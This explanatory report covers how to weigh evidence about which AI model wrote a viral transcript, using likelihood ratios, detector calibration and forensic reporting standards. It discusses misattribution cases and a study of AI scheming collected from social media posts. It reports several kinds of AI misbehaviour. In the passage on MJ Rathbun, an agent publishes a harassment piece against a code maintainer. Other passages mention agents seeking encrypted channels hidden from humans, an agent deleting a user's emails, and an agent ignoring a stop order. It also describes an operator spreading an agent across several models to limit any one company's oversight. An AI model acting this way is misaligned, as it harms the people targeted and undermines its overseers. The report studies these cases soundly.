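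Reading "98% accurate" as "98% likely to be right about this text" is a version of the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which guides expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns that evidence can fit one claim much better than another without making that claim the more likely one. How likely a claim is also depends on what else is known about the case.

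### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The prior odds are how probable a claim is, compared with its alternative, before anyone looks at the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a detector attributes 99% of lab A's texts to A, along with 12% of everyone else's. When it attributes a text to A, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.12, or about 8. If the prior probability that A was the source was 50%, the odds are now about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the prior odds were only 1 to 4, the same attribution raises them to about 2 to 1, or 67%.

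Counting texts gives the same result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts come from A. The detector attributes 198 of those and 96 of the other 800 to A, so 198 of its 294 attributions to A (67%) are correct.

The prior odds for a viral transcript depend on things like the poster's record, the product they used and how many people use each model. A forensic expert leaves that judgement to the court, but someone reading a post online has to make it themselves. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the detector's input includes the caption, or a line in which the chatbot gives its name, the result may just repeat the poster's claim. An investigator should delete both before running the test.

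### How the list of rivals changes the ratio

The invented 12% is close to a real figure. Claude Fable 5.2, the best detector in the test by Desai and colleagues, named Anthropic for 297 of the 299 Claude texts and for 290 of the 2,243 other texts, or 12.9%. That gives a likelihood ratio of 7.7. The prior odds in the collection were 299 to 2,243, about 1 to 7.5, so the posterior odds were roughly even, and only 51% of the detector's "Anthropic" answers were right.

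But the 12.9% is an average over 30 models that each supplied about 75 texts, and the models that might have written a real post won't come in those proportions. The ratio changes enormously depending on which other models are considered.

| Possible sources other than Claude | Share of their texts that Fable 5.2 attributed to Anthropic | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Claude, starting from even odds |
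| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Google models | 0 of 674 | at least about 220 | over 99% |
| All 30 other models | 12.9% | 7.7 | 88% |
| The 21 models from the other eight labs | 18.5% | 5.4 | 84% |
| Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 only | at least 89% | at most 1.1 | at most 53% |

The ratio in the first row is finite because a detector with a true error rate of 0.45% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 674 texts.

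Real collections will fall somewhere between these rows. Suppose the detector wrongly attributes to Claude 90% of the texts by Claude-like models and none by other models. The ratio is about 22 if Claude-like models wrote 5% of the texts that aren't Claude's, and 2.2 if they wrote half.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) warns in its 2015 guideline against choosing the alternative that produces the largest likelihood ratio. The alternative should be the one most relevant to the dispute. If a shop may have replaced Claude with a cheap open-weight model, a ratio of 220 against GPT and Gemini is irrelevant.

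*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that experts should report how precise their estimates are. If each text counts as an independent trial, sampling error puts the likelihood ratio of 7.7 between about 7 and 9. Reporting only that range could make the estimate look more precise than it is, because the ratio can vary from about 1 to more than 200 depending on which rival models are chosen.

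A failure to match can be more informative than a match. Fable 5.2 named another lab for only two of the 299 Claude texts, but for 87% of the other texts. That result is therefore about 130 times more likely if Claude didn't write the text. Because this estimate is based on only two misses, the true figure could be several times smaller, and it applies to long stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Even so, if Fable 5.2 names another lab for a long essay attributed to Claude, that is strong evidence against the attribution.

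### Questions that a style match can't answer

Suppose everyone agrees that Claude wrote a hostile reply, and the dispute is whether it had hidden instructions to be hostile. If the detector recognises Claude 99% of the time with or without such instructions, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.99, or 1, so a match doesn't change the odds that Claude had them. The same would be true of a perfect detector, where the ratio is 1 / 1.

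The real ratio might differ slightly from 1, because some instructions make a model harder to recognise. But a model's own style can persist even when it is imitating somebody else. *PersonalBench* (2026) tested ways of making a language model imitate particular people, and used a program called LUAR to score how similar the texts were in style. Imitations of different people had an average similarity of 0.858 to each other, compared with 0.626 for real texts by different people. The imitations' average similarity to real human writing was only 0.522.

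The instructions did leave some trace. LUAR ranked a pair of imitations with the same target above a pair with different targets about 92% of the time. So an investigator who suspects a particular hidden instruction could generate replies with and without it, then check which group the transcript resembles more. That comparison could give a ratio well away from 1, but it requires a good guess at the instruction, and a detector that only identifies the lab doesn't make this comparison.

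A match can also be weak evidence that a screenshot is unaltered. Suppose someone rewrites one sentence of a genuine 300-word answer to include a threat, and the detector recognises 98% of answers altered this way and 99% of unaltered ones. With these invented figures, a match is only 1.01 times as likely if the answer is unaltered. The detector is responding to the other sentences, so a match should barely raise confidence that the model wrote the threat.

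A lab-level match is just as unhelpful for choosing between versions. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for 97.3% of the texts by Claude Opus 5.5 and for all of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The likelihood ratio of Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 4.6 is therefore 0.97, which very slightly favors Sonnet 4.6.

Forensic scientists deal with this problem by distinguishing between source-level questions, about where a trace came from, and activity-level questions, about what somebody did. ENFSI gives the example of a suspect with an alleged victim's DNA on his hands, who says it got there through ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is. An expert who reports an enormous ratio for the source of the DNA may lead the court to think that it strongly supports the allegation of assault. Reporting that a transcript matches Claude's style can mislead in the same way when the allegation is that Claude threatened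 someone unprompted.

The Forensic Science Regulator advises experts to work out the possible ratios before testing. If the ratio would be about 1 whatever the result, they should tell the client that the method may not be able to address the issue. The investigator then needs evidence about the input or the exact words, such as the company's log.

### When evidence can be multiplied

Two likelihood ratios can be multiplied if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that once the source is fixed, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of any result in the other.

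Detectors' mistakes are far from independent. In the test by Desai and colleagues, the answer "Anthropic" had a likelihood ratio of 7.7 from Fable 5.2, 5.3 from Opus 5.5 and 4.2 from Gemini 4 Argon, which multiply to about 170. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have wrongly named Anthropic for about 12 of the 2,243 texts by other labs' models. But each of them attributed at least 89% of the 150 texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, so all three must have made the same mistake on at least 100 of those texts. This lowers the combined ratio to about 21 at most.

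This isn't surprising, since the detectors pick up many of the same features. When Opus 5.5 and Argon classified a text's prose as human-written or AI-written, about four-fifths of the points in their explanations overlapped.

Several texts from one source raise a similar problem. If somebody posts five long texts and Fable 5.2 attributes all five to Anthropic, multiplying together a ratio of 7.7 for each text gives about 27,000. But if Kimi K3 wrote all five, Fable 5.2 would probably make the same mistake each time. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were two of the 30 rival models, and allowing for those two alone limits the combined ratio to about 26.

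A second piece of evidence is more useful when its errors have a different cause from the first's. Suppose a watermark detector flags 90% of Claude's marked texts and 1% of other texts. If the other candidate is Kimi K3, a style match has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and a watermark match has a ratio of 90. Style matches mislead because the two models write alike, while the detector's false alarms come from chance patterns in the wording. Multiplying the ratios is therefore reasonable and gives about 100. But if the rival explanation is that Claude translated another chatbot's answer, the text would have Claude's style and watermark under either explanation, so both ratios and their product would be about 1.

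### What forensic science requires

ENFSI asks experts to state both explanations and to report the likelihood ratio as a number, in words, or both. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), ENFSI was working towards using this approach in nearly sixty laboratories. The table applies ENFSI's example scale to attribution, though the original scale continues past a million.

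| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first explanation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | A style match, when the alternative is the same model under hidden instructions |
| 2–10 | Weak | Fable 5.2 names Anthropic, with all 30 other models as rivals |
| 10–100 | Moderate | The invented watermark detector finds Claude's mark |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Fable 5.2 names Anthropic, with only OpenAI and Google models as rivals |
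| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Gemini 4 Carbon says that AI wrote a text from a public benchmark |

Carbon's results show why the test conditions matter. On Desai and colleagues' collection of benchmarks, it detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and raised one false alarm on 9,687 human texts, so its detection rate was about 9,400 times its false-alarm rate. On news articles published in November 2026, it flagged 78% of those that Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled as AI and 0.5% of those labelled as human, a ratio of about 160. Pangram's labels may be wrong, so the comparison isn't clean, but an investigator who applied the benchmark ratio to a new article could overstate the evidence by a factor of 60.

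The Forensic Science Regulator therefore links the form of a report to the quality of the data behind it. With enough good and relevant data, an expert gives the ratio to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10. With limited data, the expert gives only its order of magnitude. An expert relying on personal experience gives a description in words and says that it rests on experience alone. ENFSI also accepts probabilities based on expert judgement if the expert can justify them, while *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects personal probabilities and argues that every ratio should be estimated from measurements.

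The Regulator also expects methods to be validated and experts to be tested regularly on cases where the organisers know the answer, if possible without the experts knowing it is a test. Specialists in voice comparison have gone further towards matching their tests to the conditions of a case, for example by using recordings with the same compression and length as the disputed one. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* still describes how to decide whether a system is good enough for court as an open question.

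No published tool for identifying the model behind a text appears to meet this standard for viral transcripts. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* predicts that forensic linguists will increasingly face the question of which model wrote a text. ATLAS's scores and a chatbot's stated confidence are not likelihood ratios, and the published tests of both methods leave out viral transcripts. Watermark detectors come closest to meeting the standard because their owners can set the false-alarm rate in advance, but a 1% false-alarm rate still limits the likelihood ratio for a positive result to 100.

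### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

Calibration means adjusting a system's outputs so that their size can be taken literally. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, compare it to weather forecasting. If it rains on only 60% of the days with a 70% forecast, the forecaster is overconfident, even if it rains more often on those days than on days with a 50% forecast. Similarly, a detector can rank texts in the right order while greatly exaggerating the strength of the evidence.

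An investigator with a 150-word piece of advice, supposedly by Claude, could calibrate a detector as follows.

1. Ask Claude and the realistic rivals for several hundred pieces of advice each, and crop them to about 150 words.
2. Run the detector on all of them and record its raw score for Claude, x.
3. Use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to fit the numbers α and β in y = α + βx, where y is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Give Claude's texts and the rivals' texts equal weight.
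4. Convert the scores of a fresh set of texts into likelihood ratios (LR) and check them with this measure:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over Claude's texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the rivals' texts]

A lower Cllr is better, and a system that always reports a ratio of 1, which provides no information, has a Cllr of exactly 1. The formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Reporting a ratio of 1,000 for a rival's text adds a penalty of about 10, compared with 1 for reporting a ratio of 1.

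The difficult part is collecting texts that resemble the disputed one. Barlow and colleagues point out that comparable texts can be rare for a threatening letter, for example, and that nobody has defined how similar they must be. They propose two corrections that don't require separate calibration texts, and the better one beat logistic regression in about 45% of their tests. They were testing whether two texts had the same author, so their results don't show whether the corrections would work for AI models. Investigators can at least generate comparison texts from an AI model themselves, if the model is still available and they can guess roughly what the user asked.

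A chatbot's stated confidence needs the same treatment, because the same number can correspond to different accuracy in different detectors. On texts by the three biggest labs, Fable 5.2 named the right lab 99% of the time at a stated confidence of 30–40%. Argon was right only about 90% of the time at a stated confidence of 75–85%. In a separate test of naming human authors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated the highest average confidence but performed very poorly.

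Fable 5.2's confidence figure covers both the lab and the exact version, so it can be too low for the lab and too high for the version. The figure averaged at least 39% over the 973 texts from the three biggest labs. At most 16% of those answers can have been fully right, because all but 150 of the texts came from 2026 models, and Fable 5.2 almost never named the exact version of those models.

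## What has misattribution done to public understanding of AI?

Wrong attributions have led newspapers to report answers that an AI product never gave, and led prominent researchers to treat what may have been advertising as the spontaneous behaviour of machines. Corrections have often gone too far, so that some readers heard that real errors were fake and that people had written text that machines actually produced. Individual mistakes of both kinds are easy to document, but it is much harder to show how they changed what the public believes.

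### Real and faked errors in Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to all its American users. People soon shared screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to eat at least one rock a day and to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Those two were real. Other screenshots seemed to show dangerous advice about depression, smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. The New York Times had to correct an article about the errors because it included a fake answer that told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

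Google's *AI Overviews*, an explanation from the end of May, reported "a very large number of faked screenshots" and stated that the dangerous answers on those three subjects had never appeared. It also explained the real errors. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and few web pages discussed the question seriously. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article about it, and the AI Overview drew on that page and linked to it. The answer about glue came from a discussion forum.

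Google stood to benefit from this account, since every answer identified as fake made its product look less faulty. Its admissions are easier to believe than its denials because they were embarrassing and anyone could follow the link to the satirical page. For the denials, readers had only Google's word, and the company published neither its records nor a count of the fakes.

Google advised people who saw a shocking screenshot to run the search themselves, but it was also making more than a dozen technical changes to the product, including new limits on which searches produced an overview and extra restrictions for health questions. Someone who searched for advice about smoking during pregnancy after those changes might have seen no overview, whether or not a dangerous one had appeared a week earlier.

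The company also reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the different searches that produced an overview. That figure isn't an error rate, because the policies cover things such as harmful or obscene content, and an answer could be completely wrong without violating them.

The Decoder pointed out that only a thorough investigation by neutral bodies could prove or disprove Google's claims. But the same article exaggerated those claims by reporting that, according to Google, most of the shared screenshots were fake. Google had only written of "a very large number". A reader who relied on the article would have had good reason to dismiss the glue answer as another fake.

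### The Moltbook post that Andrej Karpathy shared

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, which people could read but were not supposed to join. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to files and tools and runs it at set intervals. The agents' posts included debates about whether they were conscious, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. He shared screenshots of a post about the need for private spaces where humans couldn't watch the agents talk.

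MIT Technology Review then reported that the post was fake and "was written by a human pretending to be a bot" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. According to 9to5Mac, he linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

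In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart was more careful than MIT Technology Review about who wrote the posts, suggesting that people had either written some of the viral ones or at least directed them. Suppose a man who sells a messaging app tells his agent to campaign for private messages. A language model writes the resulting post, but the idea came from the man, so it would be equally wrong to say that a human wrote the post or to present it as the agent's own idea.

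Eudaemon_0, one of the best-known agents on Moltbook, campaigned for encrypted messages between agents. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Moltbook* reports that the agent's human user had created the app it recommended. The user could have typed the posts, or could have written the campaign into the agent's instructions once and left it to run. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, studied three Moltbook agents closely and argues that machine signatures in their activity rule out human puppeteers. But even proof that a program produced a post wouldn't show who chose its subject.

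At least one account was under the wrong model's name. An account called Grok posted a tender message about its love for Elon Musk, and it had passed Moltbook's check, which relied on confirmation from Grok's real account on X. A person later admitted to setting it up with "an exploit". Alexander guesses that asking Grok on X to repeat the confirmation message would have been enough. That would make the spoof very easy, since the real Grok would have confirmed the account without anyone breaking into anything.

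The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, according to Fortune (2026). Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote that Moltbook had no way to distinguish an AI from "just a human with a script". An AI-written summary at the top of NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* went further, stating that the site "had mostly human posts". It also gave the launch date as January 2024, two years too early. Wiz's count of owners doesn't show that they wrote the posts, and somebody with 88 agents is less likely to have written all their posts by hand than somebody with one.

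### What posting times can show

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of the activity people had directed. The method relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", the timer that wakes an agent to check the site. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

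CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average four hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2 and the second more than 1.4. Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

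The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts (17.6%) had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of those, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

Li then looked for the origin of six themes that had attracted worldwide attention. For each theme, Li used software to find the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, and checked how regularly its author posted. Li also compared how common each theme was before and after an outage that began on 31 January, when a security breach forced the site offline.

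| Theme | Posting times of the first author | Fall in the theme's share after the outage | Li's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by people |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by people |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably started by people |
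| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site's instructions |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that four of the six viral themes showed strong signs of human involvement and that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the first authors and clearly autonomous accounts were rare overall. Four classified accounts picked at random would have a 51% chance of including none that looked autonomous, and a 39% chance of including at least three that looked human-influenced. The results for the viral themes are therefore about what we would expect if viral posts came from the same mix of accounts as other posts.

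The first author to use a keyword may also not have started the trend. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers the post too sophisticated for an "untrained system" and more like careful human writing, but a current language model can write one like it in seconds.

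Irregular timing is doubtful evidence of human involvement. Suppose an agent posts every half-hour without any help, but runs on a laptop that its owner opens for only eight hours a day. The long gap every night would give it a CoV of about 2.6, well inside Li's human-influenced range. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, would have a CoV of about 0.7 and count as a mixed case.

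The timer may not have been constant. Li puts the minimum gap between visits at four hours, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) quotes instructions that tell agents to check the site every 30 minutes. The study, which covers 1.3 million Moltbook posts, also found that the site changed its instructions six times in 40 days. Some changes immediately affected how agents behaved, so an agent's timing could have become irregular because Moltbook changed its instructions.

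### The outage as a natural experiment

Li had no list of posts known to be autonomous or directed, so the outage was the main check on the method. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login details, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents with attentive owners to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, well above the share among all accounts.

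Every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not that the owner was choosing what the agent posted. An enthusiast might reconnect an agent within minutes and then leave it alone.

The outage could also have made regular agents look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of zero. If it does this for two days before the outage and two days after, the long gap raises its CoV to about 1.9. Li removed intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the outage gap. If that gap stayed in the data, many of the accounts that returned quickly would have counted as human-influenced because of the outage.

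Li's paper contains inconsistencies too. Li calls the outage a 44-hour shutdown but gives start and end times nearly 68 hours apart. Li also says in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that agents running on their timers resumed before people did. Li uses the second claim to explain why 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous in the days after the restart, up from 9.2% just before it. Li finished the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

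The fall in viral themes after the outage has other possible causes. Li says hostility to humans fell 7.2-fold because it depended on people, but the phrase "my human", which Li traces to the site's own instructions, also fell almost fourfold. News interest in Moltbook peaked around the time of the outage, and many accounts never posted again, including three-quarters of those that had looked autonomous in the first ten days.

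### Did the agent or its owner decide to post?

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that no improvement in detectors could settle the origin, z, of a single post, where z = 0 if the agent produced it independently and z = 1 if a person directed it. X stands for everything an outsider can see, including the text, time, community, votes and replies.

1. Take any post that an agent produced independently.
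2. Its owner could have given it private instructions that would lead to exactly the same X, for instance to write about that subject in that style at about that time.
3. Outsiders can't see the instructions, so X is compatible with both values of z and can't determine which is true.

The argument shows that a post can't prove its own origin. But it addresses only whether both origins are possible, and a likelihood ratio depends on how often each would produce such a post. Suppose one in 100 directed posts advertises a product made by the agent's owner, but only one in 10,000 undirected posts does. A directed post is then 100 times as likely as an undirected one to be such an advertisement. Zerhoudi and colleagues present the argument as a conjecture and later conclude that nobody can attribute individual posts to either origin. That conclusion is too strong if it means that evidence can't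 make one origin much more likely.

They allow a partial exception for speed. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, the response is more likely to be the agent's own. A slow response doesn't prove that a person intervened, because the agent may have been inactive. Even a fast response may follow standing instructions, since an owner could have told the agent a week earlier to mock every new product from a certain company.

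The researchers also sorted accounts by signals such as a verified email address and a confirmed link to an owner, then compared the top and bottom 40%. Accounts in the top group took part in an average of 2.31 communities, compared with 1.15 in the bottom group. But the researchers didn't know which agents in either group acted independently, so the comparison can't show how much of the activity on Moltbook was autonomous.

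### An attack by an agent with several models

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. A 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh examined the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog.

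The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw and switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh's account doesn't identify the model that wrote the attack. A company's log might show which model it was, but would contain only part of the agent's activity. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and memory in text files that the agent can edit, and any language model can run on them, as Lewis explains. One model's words can therefore become part of another model's instructions.

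Correctly identifying the model that wrote a text can leave out another model that influenced it. The personality file for the agent MJ Rathbun included the description "scientific programming God" and, in another line, the instruction "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that second line had appeared or changed. If one company's model added it on Monday and another company's model wrote the blog post attack on Friday, a perfect attribution of the post would name only the second model.

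Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. He pointed out that the agent had been active for 59 straight hours and had researched and written long posts faster than a person could. Its posts used straight apostrophes and had many typical features of AI writing, while the operator's statement had curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes and wandered more.

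This is good evidence that no person typed the attack by hand, but it barely helps to separate the other two explanations. A model would have written just as quickly, with the same apostrophes, if the operator had ordered the attack. Much of the evidence on that question comes from the operator, who is anonymous and has a reason to play down their part. The operator claimed to have sent only short replies such as "you respond, dont ask me", and to have seen the attack only after it appeared.

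Some other evidence supports the operator's version. The agent had separately published a personality file that matched the operator's copy apart from some missing lines at the end. The agent also posted an apology and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. The file contained instructions to hold strong opinions and push back, so it is plausible that the agent attacked without a direct order, though a person may still have set its tone through the file.

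Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation makes little difference to the victims, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce whether an operator orders it or not. The explanation does matter for preventing the next attack. If the operator ordered the attack, a model should have refused the order. If nobody did, developers need to stop agents from turning a combative personality into harassment.

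The case also shows how a cautious estimate can lose its caveats as people repeat it. Shambaugh writes in his post's introduction that the agent wrote the attack autonomously, without mentioning the 25% probability he gives to the other explanations. To support those explanations, he cites Li's Tsinghua study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook's activity came from "humans masquerading as bots", though he adds that it isn't clear whether people were only prompting their agents. Li had found irregular timing in 54.8% of the accounts that posted at least five times. Those irregular accounts were fewer than 10% of all accounts, and the 54.8% is a share of accounts, not of activity.

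### Genuine transcripts used to support false claims

In 2023 Russian state media cited screenshots of ChatGPT's answers as support for political claims. Correct attribution would not fix this problem. Even if ChatGPT gave the answers exactly as shown, they would be poor evidence about politics, because whoever posts an answer can steer the model towards it. Confirming that the answers came from ChatGPT would even help the propagandist, since the audience may trust an American company's chatbot more than a Russian broadcaster.

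In 2017, Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other, and the bots drifted into repetitive, ungrammatical English. Nothing in the training encouraged them to keep to normal sentences. The transcript was genuine and correctly attributed, but news reports turned it into a story about machines that had invented a secret language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) compares this episode with reports that Moltbook's agents had asked for an encrypted channel to keep humans out.

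A post that an agent really wrote can also tell a false story. Tech Brew (2026) describes a viral Moltbook post in which an agent recounted a conversation with its owner that never took place. Readers would be wrong to treat the post as a report of a real event, even if an investigator correctly traced every word of it to the agent.

### Genuine text dismissed as fake

New model names make this mistake easy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026; Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). A screenshot from that week would have shown a name many readers had never seen. If a sceptic had asked an older chatbot without web search whether the model existed, the chatbot might well have said no, because its training data ended before the release.

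A real conversation with Fable 5 could also look forged because Anthropic's safeguards send questions that touch on certain sensitive topics to Claude Opus 4.8. The company says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A sceptic who correctly recognised the older model's writing in one of these answers might wrongly conclude that somebody had faked the screenshot.

Once people know that many screenshots of AI failures are fake, the company responsible for a real failure can cast doubt on a genuine screenshot by denying it. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. There is no evidence that Google lied about AI Overviews, but a dishonest company could have published much the same denial.

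Experiments about politicians suggest that the advantage is real. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults stories about real political scandals, with invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video. A chatbot transcript is also written evidence, so it may be similarly easy to dismiss, although people may not trust an AI company as much as they trust a politician from their own party.

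### Documented and assumed costs

Misattribution has done documented harm. The New York Times had to publish a correction withdrawing something it had told its readers. People blamed Google for answers that, by its account, it never gave, and the false Moltbook account attributed a stranger's joke to Grok. Misattribution can also hurt individuals, as when someone accused the winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI and the author was later cleared.

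Checking these claims also takes time. Stewart traced three screenshots, Shambaugh wrote several long posts about a single attack, and OpenAI had to search its customers' accounts after the "Russian troll" hoax. Some of this work is useful, as when Wiz examined Moltbook and found that the site had exposed the access keys of about 1.5 million agents, which would have let strangers post as any of them. Talk of a machine uprising may have drawn attention away from that flaw, though this is a guess.

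The effect on public belief is harder to establish. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. His remark and Karpathy's show only what two well-known people were willing to write that weekend. Li also cites an 1,800% rise in the price of a cryptocurrency linked to the site as a sign that the public believed in machine sentience. But people buy such coins when they expect others to buy them, so the price could have risen even if no buyer believed that the agents were sentient.

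The Moltbook studies by Li, Lewis and the two teams led by Zerhoudi measured what accounts posted, but not what readers believed before or after seeing the posts. An experiment could measure those beliefs by randomly assigning people to see a viral post with its original caption, the same post followed by an accurate correction, or neither. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone whether AI agents had begun, unprompted, to plot against humans. A fourth group could read the exaggerated correction that people wrote most of the site, which might leave them as misinformed as the readers who saw no correction.

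## How far can researchers rely on transcripts posted online?

A large collection of posts can show that AI systems misbehave outside the laboratory, even if some of the posts are fake. It is much weaker evidence of how often they misbehave, or which model does so most. *Scheming in the wild*, a study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, relies almost entirely on such posts. They defined scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

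### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

1. The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They collected 3,391,950 posts.
2. A fast, cheap language model threw out the clearly irrelevant ones. Its instructions told it to keep borderline cases, and 183,420 posts (5.4%) remained.
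3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each of these posts, including any images, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A post needed at least 5 to count as credible, which meant that scheming-related behaviour had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. Only 895 posts scored that high.
4. Software merged posts about the same event, and the researchers reviewed every group of three or more. One story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts. This left 698 separate incidents.

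The first 32 days contained 65 incidents and the last 32 contained 319, a 4.9-fold rise.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, which the scoring guide assigns to posts with only partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or "some credibility concerns". No incident scored 9, and the only one to score 8 was the attack on Scott Shambaugh by an unidentified model.

### Four risks and one classifier

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways in which a report could be misleading, and a remedy for each.

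| Risk | Remedy |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody faked the transcript | Opus 4.6 gives low scores to jokes, memes, scams and advertising, and judges whether the evidence is plausible |
| The poster lied or exaggerated | It lowers the score if the context is unclear or another explanation is at least as likely |
| The AI made an ordinary mistake | It must assume a mistake when in doubt |
| The behaviour happened in an experiment | It labels experiments, and the researchers leave them out |

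Every remedy relies on the same model, Opus 4.6, to read the post. It can recognise an obvious joke, but the most convincing fake screenshots are the most likely to get through. The classifier also didn't always follow its instructions. It was supposed to give 0 to any post without a transcript, yet it accepted a report, based on an email exchange, about an agent publishing malicious software. The researchers considered that report authentic. None of the four risks directly covers a genuine transcript attributed to the wrong model.

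To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models each scored 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of scores) / (average squared difference if the same scores were paired at random)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the formula squares the differences, a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two experts' scores had a kappa of 0.70. Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models.

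This shows that Opus 4.6 reads posts much as an expert does. But their agreement can't establish that a post is true, because both saw only the post and its images. If a forger had made a convincing screenshot of Claude deleting a database, both might have given it a 6. They might also have given a 6 to a real screenshot of another model's work labelled "Claude". MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the tracker's similar comparison between eight language models and expert reviewers, and agreement there can't establish that a report is true either.

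A sample of 52 posts is also too small to show how often Opus 4.6 accepts posts that an expert would reject. If it wrongly accepted only 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 367 of the 895 reports (41%) would be false. Even if it had made no such mistake in the sample, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.6%.

### The comparison with drug reactions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that, even with some false reports, researchers can use the collection to form hypotheses, follow trends and spot spikes. They compare it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can't guarantee that every Yellow Card report is accurate, but the reports are useful as a whole.

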